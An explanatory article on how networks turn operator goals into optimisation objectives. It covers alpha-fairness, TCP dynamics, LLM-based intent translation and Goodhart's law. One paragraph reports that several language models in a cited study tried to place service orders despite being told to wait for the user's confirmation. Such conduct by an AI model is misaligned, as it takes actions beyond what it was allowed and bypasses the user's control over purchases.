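1 ÷ x^α = 2 ÷ (1 − x)^α

((1 − x) ÷ x)^α = 2

x = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(1/α))

The 2 is there because the long flow uses capacity on both links, so each unit it gains takes one unit from each short flow. The total throughput is x + 2(1 − x), or 2 − x.

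| Alpha | Objective | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum throughput | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Proportional fairness | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| 2 | Minimum potential delay fairness | 0.414 | 0.586 | 1.586 |
| Towards infinity | Max-min fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Under max-min fairness, one flow's rate can be raised only by lowering the rate of another flow that has the same rate or less. Under proportional fairness, no change to the rates can make the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses. For example, raising the long flow's rate from 0.333 to 0.4 is a gain of 20 per cent, but it lowers the rate of each of the two short flows by 10 per cent, so the gains and losses are equal. Minimum potential delay fairness minimises the sum of the times that the three flows would each take to send one unit of data.

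With logarithmic utility and equal weights, the long flow gets a third of a link's capacity whatever the gain is. An operator who wants it to get half has to change the objective.

Longer routes widen the differences between objectives. *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2000) derives the rates for a chain of any length. In a chain of ten links, where the maximum total rate is 10, proportional fairness gives the long flow a rate of 1/11, for a total of 9.2 across all flows. Max-min fairness gives the long flow 1/2, for a total of 5.5.

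An operator could also give the long flow 0.414 on two links by keeping logarithmic utility and assigning that flow a weight of 1.414. On ten links, however, that weight gives the long flow 0.12, while an alpha of 2 gives it 0.24. Two objectives that produce the same rates today can produce different ones after the network changes, so an operator can't choose between them from current rates alone.

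Fairness can reduce throughput more in a shared radio channel than on wires. In the Aloha protocol, users transmit at random, and a packet gets through only if nobody else transmits in the same time slot. By the formula in *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (Xie and Weber, 2016), a single user can fill every slot, but two users with equal access succeed in only half of the slots between them, and ten succeed in 39 per cent. The paper also cites cases in other settings where a higher alpha does not trade throughput for fairness.

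### The hidden objective in TCP

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end of a connection and sets how fast they send data. The version that Kelly analysed in 2003 keeps a window, the number of packets it has sent but the receiver hasn't yet acknowledged. Each acknowledgement adds 1/window to the window, and each lost packet halves it. Kelly showed that the equilibrium of this update rule is approximately alpha-fair, with an alpha of 2, even though the rule contains no utility function.

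Kelly's general version of the rule adds *a* × window^*n* for each acknowledgement and subtracts *b* × window^*m* for each sign of congestion. The equilibrium has an alpha of *m* − *n*, which for TCP is 1 − (−1) = 2. Editing *n* therefore changes how the network shares its capacity, even though an engineer may think of it as tuning how fast the window grows. Changing only one of *a* and *b* also moves the equilibrium, although both look like gains. Doubling both leaves the equilibrium unchanged, whereas doubling only *a* raises a flow's rate by about 41 per cent at the same rate of packet loss.

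TCP's hidden objective also favours short distances. A flow's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its round-trip time, the time it takes a packet to reach the other end and its acknowledgement to return. In the two-link network, if the long flow's round trip takes twice as long as the others', its weight drops to a quarter and its rate falls from 0.414 to 0.26, which is less than it would get under proportional fairness.

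This bias can affect what companies build. Kelly considers a firm deciding where to put a cache, a server that keeps copies of popular files. Users would reach one site over two short, congested links, and the other over one short, congested link and one long, empty link. Once the long link's round-trip time is about two and a half times a short link's, users get faster downloads from the nearer site, even though those downloads use twice as much of the scarce capacity. Kelly expects decisions like this to leave long links underused and short ones overbuilt.

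### When tuning decides the outcome

The proof that gain doesn't matter assumes that senders always know the current price. In the single-link example, each adjustment lasts a full second, even if the load changes. This does no harm at gains of 1 and 2. At a gain of 6, the rate jumps from 5 to 14, drops to 2.5, jumps back to 13.7, and ends up alternating indefinitely between about 2.8 and 13.9. The equilibrium is still 10 megabits, but the rate never settles there. It averages 8.3 megabits, so the sender gets less data through than it would with a lower gain. The threshold for this oscillation on this link is a gain of 5.

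The companion notes *Lecture-25* derive a limit for one sender on one link. Near the equilibrium, the rate settles only if the product of the gain, the round-trip time and a measure of how sharply marked traffic grows with load stays below π/2 (about 1.57). If the round-trip time doubles, the highest safe gain halves. Kelly reports a similar limit, due to Vinnicombe, for networks with many links and senders. Each sender can check it from its own window and round-trip time. Both results hold only near the equilibrium, so the rates in a network that starts far from it, for instance after a cable break, could still fail to settle.

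Too little gain is also a problem. Since each acknowledgement adds 1/window, the window in Kelly's version of TCP grows by about one packet per round trip. On a 10-gigabit path with a round trip of a tenth of a second, a full window is about 83,000 packets of 1,500 bytes. After a single loss halves the window, TCP needs nearly 42,000 round trips to recover, or more than an hour. Few transfers will last long enough to reach the equilibrium, even if it is the one the operator wants.

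Engineers proposed a fix in which large windows grow by a constant amount for each acknowledgement. Kelly cites experiments showing that this substantially improved long-distance transfers and had a negligible effect on other traffic. But it changes *n* from −1 to 0, which changes alpha from 2 to 1, so engineers can't change the speed of adjustment here without also changing the objective. Kelly notes that wider use would raise concerns about fairness between different forms of TCP.

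Changing the objective can make a network less stable. Multiplying TCP's increase by the square of the round-trip time removes the bias against distant users, but according to Kelly, it also risks instability on routes with long round-trip times and low rates. An operator who adopts a fairer objective may therefore have to retune the controller before users benefit.

Even a stable network fluctuates, because packets arrive and get lost at random. In one variant that Kelly analyses, the typical fluctuation in a flow's rate is about √(*b*/2) of its average, where *b* is the fraction by which the window shrinks at each sign of congestion. The fluctuation is 50 per cent when *b* is 1/2 and 25 per cent when *b* is 1/8. If an engineer reduces *a* in proportion to *b*, the average rate stays the same but the network adapts more slowly. Someone on a video call would notice the difference between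 the two settings, although both have the same objective.

### What a new objective cannot do

No objective can create capacity. In the two-link network, the total is 2 − x for every alpha, so any gain for the long flow lowers the total by the same amount. Doubling both capacities while keeping alpha at 1 would raise the total and give the long flow 0.667, more than any alpha gives it on the original links. New links can therefore raise both the long flow's rate and the total here, which no change of goal can do, even though Meadows puts them near the bottom of her list.

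When a network's capacity doubles, every flow's rate doubles, because alpha-fair utilities preserve each flow's share as capacity grows. Borst, Walton and Zwart (2012), in *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness*, proved that in many settings no other utility functions do this. For an operator who wants shares to stay in proportion as the network expands, choosing an objective therefore means choosing alpha and the weights.

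The two-link figures also make the theory look more exact than it is. The rule that Kelly, Maulloo and Tan analysed maximises utility minus a congestion cost, which only approximates a hard limit on capacity, so the rates it reaches can be slightly above or below the ideal rates. A steeper price brings them closer to the ideal but also lowers the highest safe gain. In another version, each link raises its price while traffic exceeds capacity and lowers it when there is spare capacity. A queue grows and shrinks in the same way, so its length can serve as the price. This version can enforce the capacity limit exactly at equilibrium, but delay can make it unstable too.

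Concave utility is a more doubtful assumption. Massoulié and Roberts argue that a download is worth nothing below some minimum speed, because people give up on it. Suppose 100 identical downloads share a link of 1 megabit per second, and each needs at least 20 kilobits per second to be worthwhile. Any positive alpha gives each download 10 kilobits per second, which is too slow to be useful. Admitting only 50 would give each of those the 20 kilobits per second it needs. Massoulié and Roberts recommend this kind of admission control for overloaded links. It adds a rule about who may use the link, which changing alpha cannot do.

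Without concavity, an objective can have several peaks, and a controller may stop at a low one. Controllers that learn by trial and error have a similar weakness. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) trained groups of software agents to maximise an alpha-fair combination of their rewards. In theory, the agents improve steadily towards a point where none can do better for the group by changing its own behaviour alone, although several changing together still might. In tests on two games about shared resources, the alpha-fair agents earned a higher total reward than agents trained to maximise the total itself, so the latter must have stopped short of the true maximum. When learners are imperfect, training them on a slightly different objective may raise a quantity more than training them to maximise it directly.

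The table for the two-link network also assumes that the same three flows continue forever. Massoulié and Roberts simulated a chain of links where downloads arrived at random and left when they finished. Proportional fairness then lost its advantage over max-min fairness, which left fewer downloads in progress on average, so they finished sooner. Slowing the long flows frees capacity for the short ones, but the long flows then stay longer and accumulate. Massoulié and Roberts had no evidence that this holds for other networks.

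They also found that some changes to the objective matter less than an operator might hope. On a single link, giving one class of customers twice the weight of another sped up their short downloads, but very long downloads ran at almost the same speed in both classes because they mostly use whatever capacity the shorter ones leave. Always serving the download with the least data remaining worked much better. With a realistic mix of sizes on a link at two-thirds load, it made downloads of every size faster than equal sharing did, though it would be very complex to implement.

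### Is alpha a parameter or a goal?

Alpha determines which combination of rates counts as best, not how strongly or how fast a controller acts, so it belongs to the objective. Engineers still routinely call it a parameter, and they can change it in a configuration file as easily as a gain. Meadows allowed for such cases when she wrote that goals can be parameters.

One way to tell whether a number is a parameter or part of the objective is to change it, let the network settle under the same demand, and compare the new rates with the old ones. The number is strictly a parameter if the rates are the same, and part of the objective if they differ, even if engineers call it a parameter. By this test, a stable gain is a parameter, while alpha and the weights are part of the objective. The two categories can overlap, since the exponent *n* in TCP affects both how fast the rates adjust and where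 they settle.

The test also makes the claim about goals partly circular. If every number that moves the equilibrium counts as part of the objective, then by definition tuning can't move it. The claim still has content because Kelly's result identifies a large set of numbers, one or more for every sender, that have no effect on the equilibrium anywhere in their stable range, so adjusting them within that range can't give the long flow more capacity.

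A parameter in the objective does not always have high leverage. Raising alpha by 8 per cent, from 2 to 2.16, moves the long flow's rate only from 0.414 to 0.420. The gain has more leverage than alpha when it is near the edge of stability. In the single-link example, raising the gain by about the same percentage, from 4.8 to 5.2, makes a rate that would settle at 10 megabits swing indefinitely between about 6.9 and 12.4.

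Apart from the ethics, alpha is also difficult to choose because, as Chen and Hooker object, it has no apparent meaning outside the formula. A manager who believes that rural customers deserve better service has no obvious way to turn that belief into a value such as 1.5 or 3. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2024) describes the usual workaround of trying several values and checking afterwards whether the results look acceptable.

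One proposal keeps efficiency as the objective and makes fairness a constraint. The constraint is equivalent to a minimum score on Jain's index, which is 1 when everyone receives the same amount and 1/*n* when one of *n* users receives everything. In the two-link network, maximising total throughput with a score of at least 0.926 gives the long flow a third of a link's capacity, the same share as setting alpha to 1. A manager may find a minimum score easier to defend than a value of alpha.

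## How does an operator's goal become something the network can optimise?

Operators state their goals in words, but a controller needs a formula that specifies a metric to improve, limits to respect and whose service counts. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes an experimental Ericsson system that does this conversion for a radio access network. The system has three parts, called agents. An interpreter, built on a language model, turns the operator's sentence into a structured template. An optimiser turns the template into a mathematical problem and searches for settings that solve it. A controller, trained by trial and error in a simulator, uses those settings to decide how to send each packet.

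The controller makes each decision in less than a millisecond, and the optimiser adjusts its settings once a second. After writing the template, the interpreter runs again only if the network keeps missing a requirement.

One goal in the paper's experiments is for a cell to carry as much data as possible while serving both mobile broadband users and critical traffic. The broadband users get best-effort service, which promises no particular speed. The critical traffic gets a guarantee of 99.99 per cent reliability, which means at most one packet in 10,000 may be lost.

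### From a sentence to a template

A number and a unit are not enough to define a requirement. A minimum of 7 megabits per second could apply to the average measurement or the worst one, and to each user or the whole cell. The template has a separate field for each of these choices, and Demirel and colleagues give examples of how an operator's words fill them:

| Operator's words | Metric | How to combine measurements | Applies to | Instruction |
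|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise mean cell throughput | Throughput | Mean | Each cell | Maximise |
| Minimum user rate above 7 Mbps | Throughput | Minimum | Each user | At least 7 |
| Mean block errors below 10% | Block error rate | Mean | Each user | At most 10 |
| 95th-percentile delay under 10 ms | Delay | 95th percentile | Each user | At most 10 |

The optimiser treats every template as a problem of the same form:

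minimise f(ω), subject to gᵢ(ω) ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i

Here ω stands for the settings that the optimiser can change. The function f is the objective, such as energy use or delay, and each g is a metric that must stay within its limit b. Reversing the signs gives a maximisation with minimum requirements, so the two-service goal becomes:

maximise broadband throughput + critical throughput, subject to critical reliability ≥ 0.9999

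Broadband users count towards this objective but have no constraint of their own. A solution that cut their speed to almost nothing would be acceptable if it were the only way to keep the critical traffic reliable. An operator who wants to prevent this has to add a minimum broadband speed to the goal.

### Why a valid template can still be wrong

The interpreter's translator is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that Ericsson says is small enough to run on current 5G hardware. To fine-tune it, the researchers generated 30,000 templates and wrote three versions of the matching request for each, in styles ranging from formal standards language to casual speech. They then compared the original and fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples not used in training.

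| Share of outputs | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | 100% | 100% |
| Correct objective | 45% | 100% |
| Correct constraints | 21.5% | 98% |
| Whole template correct | 11.3% | 98% |

A valid template has all the required fields in the right places, so the next program can read it, but it may still not describe the operator's goal. The original model produced 1,000 valid templates, and 887 described a different problem from the reference. Most of these left out a constraint the operator had asked for, added one the operator had not asked for, or did both.

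Suppose an operator wants the 95th-percentile delay to stay under 10 milliseconds, but the template applies that limit to the mean. If 90 packets out of 100 take 5 milliseconds and the other ten take 40, the mean is 8.5 milliseconds. The network meets the template's constraint, but the 95th-percentile delay is 40 milliseconds, four times the operator's limit. A template that limits the mean and one that limits the 95th percentile are both valid, and they differ in only one field.

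Half of the fine-tuned model's 20 wrong templates had the wrong scope. This mistake is easy to overlook but can change a requirement completely. For example, ten users who share 7 megabits per second equally meet a minimum of 7 megabits per second for the cell, but each gets a tenth of what the same minimum for each user would require.

Device settings have the same problem. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, compare two network switch commands that differ only in their endings, "mac-limit 10" and "mac-limit 1". The first lets up to ten hardware addresses use a port, and the second allows only one. A standard measure of text similarity scores the pair 0.933 out of 1, and a syntax checker would accept both.

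Ericsson's test scores also need careful interpretation, because researchers generated the test requests in the same way as the training requests and accepted only one template as correct for each. The original model lost marks for plausible choices that did not follow Ericsson's conventions, so its score of 11.3 per cent probably understates how well it could interpret the requests. The score of 98 per cent after fine-tuning shows that the model learned those conventions, but real operators may phrase their goals in ways that the generator never produced.

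In a newer paper, *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks*, the same team (Demirel, Wang and Soldati, 2026) tested a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,000 synthetic requests. Every template was again valid, but 92 per cent had the correct meaning, so 80 requests produced a usable template for the wrong goal. The earlier figure was 98 per cent, though the change of model makes the two hard to compare. Each translation took about three seconds, which is fast enough because the interpreter does not take part in the controller's millisecond decisions.

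### What the preference weights do

For every packet, a base station has to decide how densely to pack data into the radio signal. Dense packing carries more bits, but a phone with a weak signal is less likely to decode them. If decoding fails, the station sends the packet again, up to four times. Ericsson's controller chooses among 28 combinations of signal type and error protection, and each attempt earns it two rewards:

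r₁ = bits in the packet ÷ R if the attempt succeeds, or 0 if it fails

r₂ = −(radio resources used) ÷ R

R is the total amount of radio resources available, and dividing by it lets the same controller work in cells with different bandwidths. A preference weight, ω, between 0 and 1 combines the two rewards:

reward = ω × r₁ + (1 − ω) × r₂

Suppose every attempt uses all the available resources. Cautious packing delivers 2 bits per unit of resource at the first attempt, while dense packing carries 4 bits but needs three attempts. With a weight of 0.3, cautious packing scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 and dense packing scores 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9, so the controller packs cautiously. With a weight of 0.8, the scores are 1.4 and 2.6, so it packs densely. Yet dense packing delivers only 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3 bits per unit of resource used, compared with 2 for cautious packing. At high weights,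 repeated attempts barely affect the reward.

Demirel and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of three cells with ten users streaming video, which they ran 480 times for each weight. With the weight near 0, almost every transmission succeeded but throughput was low. Throughput peaked at a weight of about 0.34, and spectral efficiency, the amount of data delivered per unit of radio spectrum, peaked at about 0.5. With the weight near 1, about 60 per cent of transmitted blocks had errors. An engineer who sets the weight to 1, thinking it means "how much delivering data matters", will deliver less data than one who sets it to 0.34.

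Varying the weights traces out a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which improving one reward means worsening the other. The front is defined by the two rewards, not by the quantities that users notice. A weight near 1 is on the front because it packs the most bits into each packet, but a weight of 0.34 gives users both higher throughput and fewer errors.

A weighted sum can also miss a compromise that an operator would like. If three policies earn rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no choice of weights favours the (4, 4) policy. With weights that sum to 1, it always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

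The weights matter most when the network is busy. In another simulation, gamers and people browsing the web shared the same cells, and each service had its own weight. With 18 gamers and light web traffic, many pairs of weights gave similar speeds because there was enough capacity. With 108 gamers and six times as much web traffic, each service reached its best speed only within a small range of pairs, and that range was different for the two services.

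### Finding the weights for two services

The optimiser has no formula for how throughput or reliability depends on the weights, so it has to learn from measurements. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials. The optimiser tries a pair of weights, measures the result, and fits a statistical model that predicts throughput and reliability for untried pairs, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then chooses the pair with the best combination of likely improvement and likelihood of meeting the constraints.

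Every trial affects the people using the cell, so the optimiser searches only near the best pair it has found so far. The search area grows after successes and shrinks after failures. In a separate simulation with a 10 per cent limit on each user's block errors, this restriction reduced violations and made throughput steadier.

Demirel and colleagues ran the optimiser and controller on the two-service goal for two simulated minutes. After a warm-up period, the critical traffic's weight settled near 0, which made its transmissions very cautious. The broadband weight settled near 0.45. Reliability exceeded 99.99 per cent in 94 per cent of the run, and the few lost packets came during deep fades, brief periods when the radio signal almost disappeared.

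The other 6 per cent of the run is about seven seconds, which is a long time for a service with a guarantee. How serious this is depends on the period over which reliability is measured. The team's newer paper calculates it for each second, so a single loss in a second with fewer than 10,000 packets is enough to miss 99.99 per cent. Over a minute, the same loss might be well within the limit. The original goal doesn't specify a period, so someone has to choose one before anybody can tell whether the network has met the goal.

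In the newer paper, Demirel and colleagues repeated the test and the weights settled at about the same values. Over 100 runs, they also compared the system with the standard 5G method, which aims for a fixed rate of block errors and needs a separate setting for each service. For critical traffic, the median block error rate was 0.39 per cent, against 0.91 per cent for the standard method with a 1 per cent target. For streaming, the median speed was 23.2 megabits per second, against 19.4 for the standard method with a 10 per cent target. A learned controller that the team trained only for throughput reached 23.0, so using one controller for both services did not reduce streaming speed. All the results come from simulations.

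The broadband weight of 0.45 also differs from the 0.34 that maximised throughput in the earlier test with ten streaming users. According to the newer paper, the best weight depends on network conditions. An engineer therefore can't set the weight once and leave it, even if the operator's goal never changes.

### Are the weights parameters or goals?

Demirel and colleagues call the weights "hyperparameters" that tune the controller, and also say they express the preference among the operator's objectives. Both descriptions are correct because the system has one control loop inside another. In the outer loop, the optimiser changes the weights to reach the goal of high throughput with a minimum level of reliability, just as the antenna controller changes its transmit power to reach 20 megabits per second. In the inner loop, the weights define the reward that the controller maximises. There,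 the weights meet the earlier test for being part of an objective, because changing them and letting the cell settle produces different speeds and error rates.

An engineer who moved the critical traffic's weight from 0 to 0.5 would change the controller's goal, but probably not for long, because the optimiser would detect the drop in reliability and start moving the weight back. Changing the constraint from 99.99 per cent to 99 per cent would have a lasting effect, because the optimiser would allow any weights that met the new limit. This fits Meadows's view that goals have more leverage than parameters, but only for the goal of the outermost loop, since the rest of the system may correct an inner loop's goal like any other setting.

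Preference weights also make goals easier to change. A conventional learning controller has a single fixed reward, so a new goal usually requires retraining. Ericsson's controller was trained with weights across the whole range from 0 to 1, and it can switch between them while the network is running.

However, the controller can't optimise for a goal outside its two rewards. An operator could write a valid template for minimising electricity use, but this controller can only make packets denser or sparser, so no weighting of the rewards will make it switch off an antenna at night. The engineers limited which goals an operator could achieve with the controller when they chose its rewards.

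If goals strongly affect what a network does, so do mistakes in translating them. A poorly chosen gain makes a controller slow or unstable, which engineers can usually notice. A template with the wrong scope can be harder to notice, because every part of the system may still work smoothly while producing a result that nobody asked for.

### When a goal has more than one meaning

Some translation errors occur because the operator's request is incomplete. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* that even a language model that wrote perfect code would still lack the information an operator had left out. Their main example is a conflict over rule priority.

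Networks exchange announcements, called routes, about which addresses they can reach. A router checks each route against an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. In the example, an operator asks for a new rule that accepts routes to a certain block of addresses if they carry a certain tag. An existing rule rejects any route that has passed through a particular outside network. Some routes match both rules. The router accepts these routes if the new rule goes at the top of the list and rejects them if it goes at the bottom.

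The operator's request doesn't specify a priority for the new rule, and either order could be right. The operator may intend the new rule as an exception to the old one, or may have forgotten that the old one exists. Even if the language model writes the new rule correctly, it has no basis for choosing where to put it.

Such overlaps are common in some networks. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access control lists, which determine what traffic may pass, in a large cloud provider's network. They found overlapping rules in 69 lists, 48 of which had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7 per cent of 11,088 lists had overlapping rules with conflicting actions. That share falls to about 18.6 per cent after excluding cases where one rule is a narrower version of another, such as an exception to a general ban. Overlaps were rarer in the campus's route rules, appearing in only two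 of 169 lists. These figures count places where a new rule could be ambiguous, not mistakes operators have made.

Ambiguity also lowers translation scores. Alsamarneh and Alhussein built a test of 198 requests, most of them vague about the task or the values it needed. One asked for live traffic statistics on "the port serving our core switch uplink" without identifying the port. Without extra information, a fine-tuned model produced exactly the right command only 20 per cent of the time. Supplying the general form of the command raised this to 67 per cent. The model and task differ from Ericsson's, but the result suggests that 98 per cent accuracy on clear requests is a poor guide to how a translator will handle vague ones.

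### Questions, confirmation and independent checks

The most direct remedy is to ask the operator. Clarify, a prototype by Mondal and colleagues, finds a route that two versions of the list would treat differently and shows the operator both outcomes, and the operator picks the right one. This is easier than deciding where to put the rule, because the operator doesn't need to remember the rest of the list. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions, so a list with 100 overlapping rules would need about seven questions.

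The evidence for Clarify is still limited. The prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list, and its creators call it a toy demonstration. On a small artificial network, they built 14 routing policies with 17 questions, and GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software should ask the operator, instead of choosing a reasonable default, if two different changes both pass every check but would send some traffic along different paths. It names overlapping rules and unclear priorities as the most common causes. An equivalent test for Ericsson's system would look for two templates that both fit the operator's words but lead to different weights, as a one-second and a one-minute measure of reliability easily could.

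To apply this test, software first has to notice that a second reading exists. One inexpensive way is to have the model translate the same request several times and see whether the results agree. Alsamarneh and Alhussein turn the amount of disagreement into a score:

uncertainty = −Σ p log p ÷ log K

K is the number of translations, and p is the share of them that give a particular command. Five identical translations score 0, even if they all make the same mistake, and five different ones score 1. If four agree and one differs, the score is 0.31. Higher scores tended to identify riskier translations, but they were a poor guide to the actual chance of an error, especially when the model had little context.

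The model's uncertainty about individual words can help choose which question to ask. Uncertainty about values, such as a port number, tended to occur when the request lacked details, while uncertainty about a command's fixed keywords tended to occur when the task description was vague.

Another remedy is to show the operator the software's interpretation and wait for approval. *Refining Network Intents for Self-Driving Networks* (2020) introduced Nile, a language close enough to ordinary English for an operator to correct a request before the network acts on it. In *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025), operators review a structured version of their request, and the software revises it until they confirm it is correct.

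Confirmation works well for errors that are visible in the text, such as a wrong port or a missing constraint, but less well for the conflict between route rules. An operator who reads "accept routes to these addresses if they carry this tag" will see what they asked for and approve it, because the problem is in another rule that isn't on the screen. Ericsson's templates are readable, but a busy manager may not notice that a field reads "per cell" instead of "per user".

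It is also safer to have separate software block any order that a person hasn't approved, because a language model may not follow an instruction to wait for approval. *An Agentic Framework for Intent Co-Creation in 6G NaaS* (Trantzas, Agko and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models as assistants for ordering network services. The models had to choose four products from a catalogue, calculate the cost for a week and prepare an order. None matched all of an expert's choices, though the best one found three of the four products and got the cost and dates right. The researchers had told the models never to place an order without the user's explicit confirmation, but at least three tried to. These were small models, and stronger ones may follow the instruction more reliably.

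Independent checks need less of the operator's time. Clarify uses Batfish, a program that predicts router behaviour from configuration files, to verify each new rule against a formal summary of the request. But GPT-4 writes both the rule and the summary, so if both misstate the request in the same way, the check will pass. The operator therefore also reads the summary, which is short because it covers only one rule.

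A check can also compare a new goal with those already in force. *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) proposes a system that validates the form of each translated policy, looks for conflicts with existing policies, and refers any it can't resolve to the operator. This would catch the overlap between the two route rules, as long as the software lets the operator decide which rule takes priority.

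However, checks can't distinguish between two acceptable readings if no existing requirement covers the disputed routes, because both versions of the list will pass. Bilal and colleagues add that even a sound checker covers only the properties and network conditions in its model, so it can't rule out problems caused by outdated information or faulty equipment. A change that is safe once complete can also cause problems partway through, when only some routers have the new rules.

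Hossain and Aljoby leave open which properties a system can guarantee before deployment and which it can confirm only by measuring the live network. Software can verify in advance that a template is valid and doesn't contradict an existing policy. But delivery of 99.99 per cent of critical packets depends partly on the radio signal, so checking the template can't guarantee it.

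## What happens when the metric is a poor stand-in for the goal?

Software can translate an operator's instruction perfectly and still serve the operator's goal badly, because the metric a controller optimises usually captures only part of what people want. If an operator wants satisfied customers but asks for the highest average download speed, the controller will maximise speed. Speed and satisfaction may rise together for years, but they are most likely to stop doing so once a controller optimises strongly for one of them.

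### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Central banks ran into this problem in the 1970s. They couldn't control inflation directly, so many of them set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets.

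Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark is in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In *Goodhart's law*, a short account of how the phrase caught on, he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Goodhart (2006) nevertheless used it to examine inflation in the euro area. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

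The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying public programmes. He argued that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. Yaqoob and colleagues apply this principle, known as Campbell's law, to self-driving networks. Campbell's examples include Soviet factories that made their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, when their production target was a weight, and their smallest when it was a number of items.

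Both laws describe people changing their behavior because a metric has started to matter to them. Some of them will manipulate it deliberately, which is a security problem. A controller has no personal stake in the metric, but it can cause a similar failure because a search through enough settings will find any that raise the score without serving the goal.

### When a higher score stops helping

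Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe this kind of search with a short equation:

M = G + ξ

G is how well an outcome serves the goal, M is its score on the metric, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Optimising means keeping only the outcomes that score above a threshold, then repeatedly raising that threshold. For example, an engineer might test thousands of antenna settings and keep the few that score best. A setting can score well because it serves the goal or because its discrepancy happens to be large.

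Suppose both quantities vary as people's heights do, so that extreme values are very rare. If they are also unrelated, the average value of G among the outcomes that pass a high threshold is approximately

threshold × variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of ξ)

If the goal has four times the variance of the discrepancy, four fifths of every increase in the score is real improvement in the goal. The metric becomes less informative among settings that all score extremely well, because the small differences between their scores are a poor guide to which setting is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi still call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving.

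The result changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are fairly common, as they are with personal fortunes. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the discrepancy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises such results as showing that the correlation between score and goal falls to zero and then becomes negative as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

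In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is poorly served. In one case of their formula, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the goal fall even faster, so the weight of the tail matters less here than how the discrepancy and the goal are related.

To apply these proofs, an operator must know how the discrepancy between its metric and its goal behaves. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring real tails to future work, but for some network metrics an operator can find the discrepancy with simple arithmetic.

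### Saving energy by dropping customers

Engineers often judge the efficiency of a radio network by the energy it uses per bit of data. Suppose a cell spends 60 joules on 90 bits for users near the antenna and 40 joules on 10 bits for distant users, who need a stronger signal. Real cells send far more data per joule, but only the proportions matter here. The cell's score is

(60 + 40) ÷ (90 + 10) = 1.0 joule per bit

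If an engineer installs an amplifier that saves 10 per cent on every transmission, the score improves to 0.9. Everyone gets the same service for less electricity, so the metric and the goal agree. But if the controller is also free to refuse connections, it can drop the distant users:

60 ÷ 90 = 0.67 joules per bit

This is a much better score than the amplifier achieves, and it ends the distant users' service.

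Each bit for a distant user takes 4 joules, which is more than the average, so dropping the distant users lowers the average to 0.67 joules per bit. Some of the remaining users are farther away than others, so a few of them will need more than this new average, and dropping them would improve the score again. The controller can keep improving its score this way until only the user who needs the least energy per bit is left. A lower gain would only slow this down.

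Older equipment can hide the flaw for years. Suppose the base station also uses 400 joules for cooling and electronics, however little it transmits. Serving everyone then takes 500 ÷ 100 = 5.0 joules per bit, while serving only the near users takes 460 ÷ 90 = 5.1. The controller keeps the distant users because their traffic spreads the fixed energy use over more bits. If the operator buys a more efficient model that cuts the fixed use to 100 joules, the two scores become 2.0 and 1.8, and the same controller with the same objective drops the distant users.

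### How avoiding packet loss slowed the internet

Bufferbloat, the long delay that oversized router buffers cause, is a real case of a metric that stopped matching its goal. In the early internet, buffers were too small. Bursts of traffic overflowed them, computers resent the lost packets, and in 1986 the resent packets clogged a large part of the network. Gettys and Nichols (2012), in *Bufferbloat*, recount how engineers had to campaign for bigger buffers. The usual recommendation was enough memory to hold a tenth of a second of traffic, which is 25 kilobytes on a 2-megabit-per-second link.

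Memory then became so cheap that manufacturers could no longer buy chips as small as home equipment needed, and a larger buffer meant fewer lost packets. But most senders slow down only when they detect a loss. If the buffer is large, a sender keeps speeding up until it has filled the buffer, and every packet then has to wait behind everything already in the queue. A buffer of 1 megabyte holds 8 megabits. On a link of 2 megabits per second, a full one adds

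8 ÷ 2 = 4 seconds

of delay. On a link of 100 megabits per second, the same buffer adds 0.08 seconds, so a size that suits one customer can ruin another's connection.

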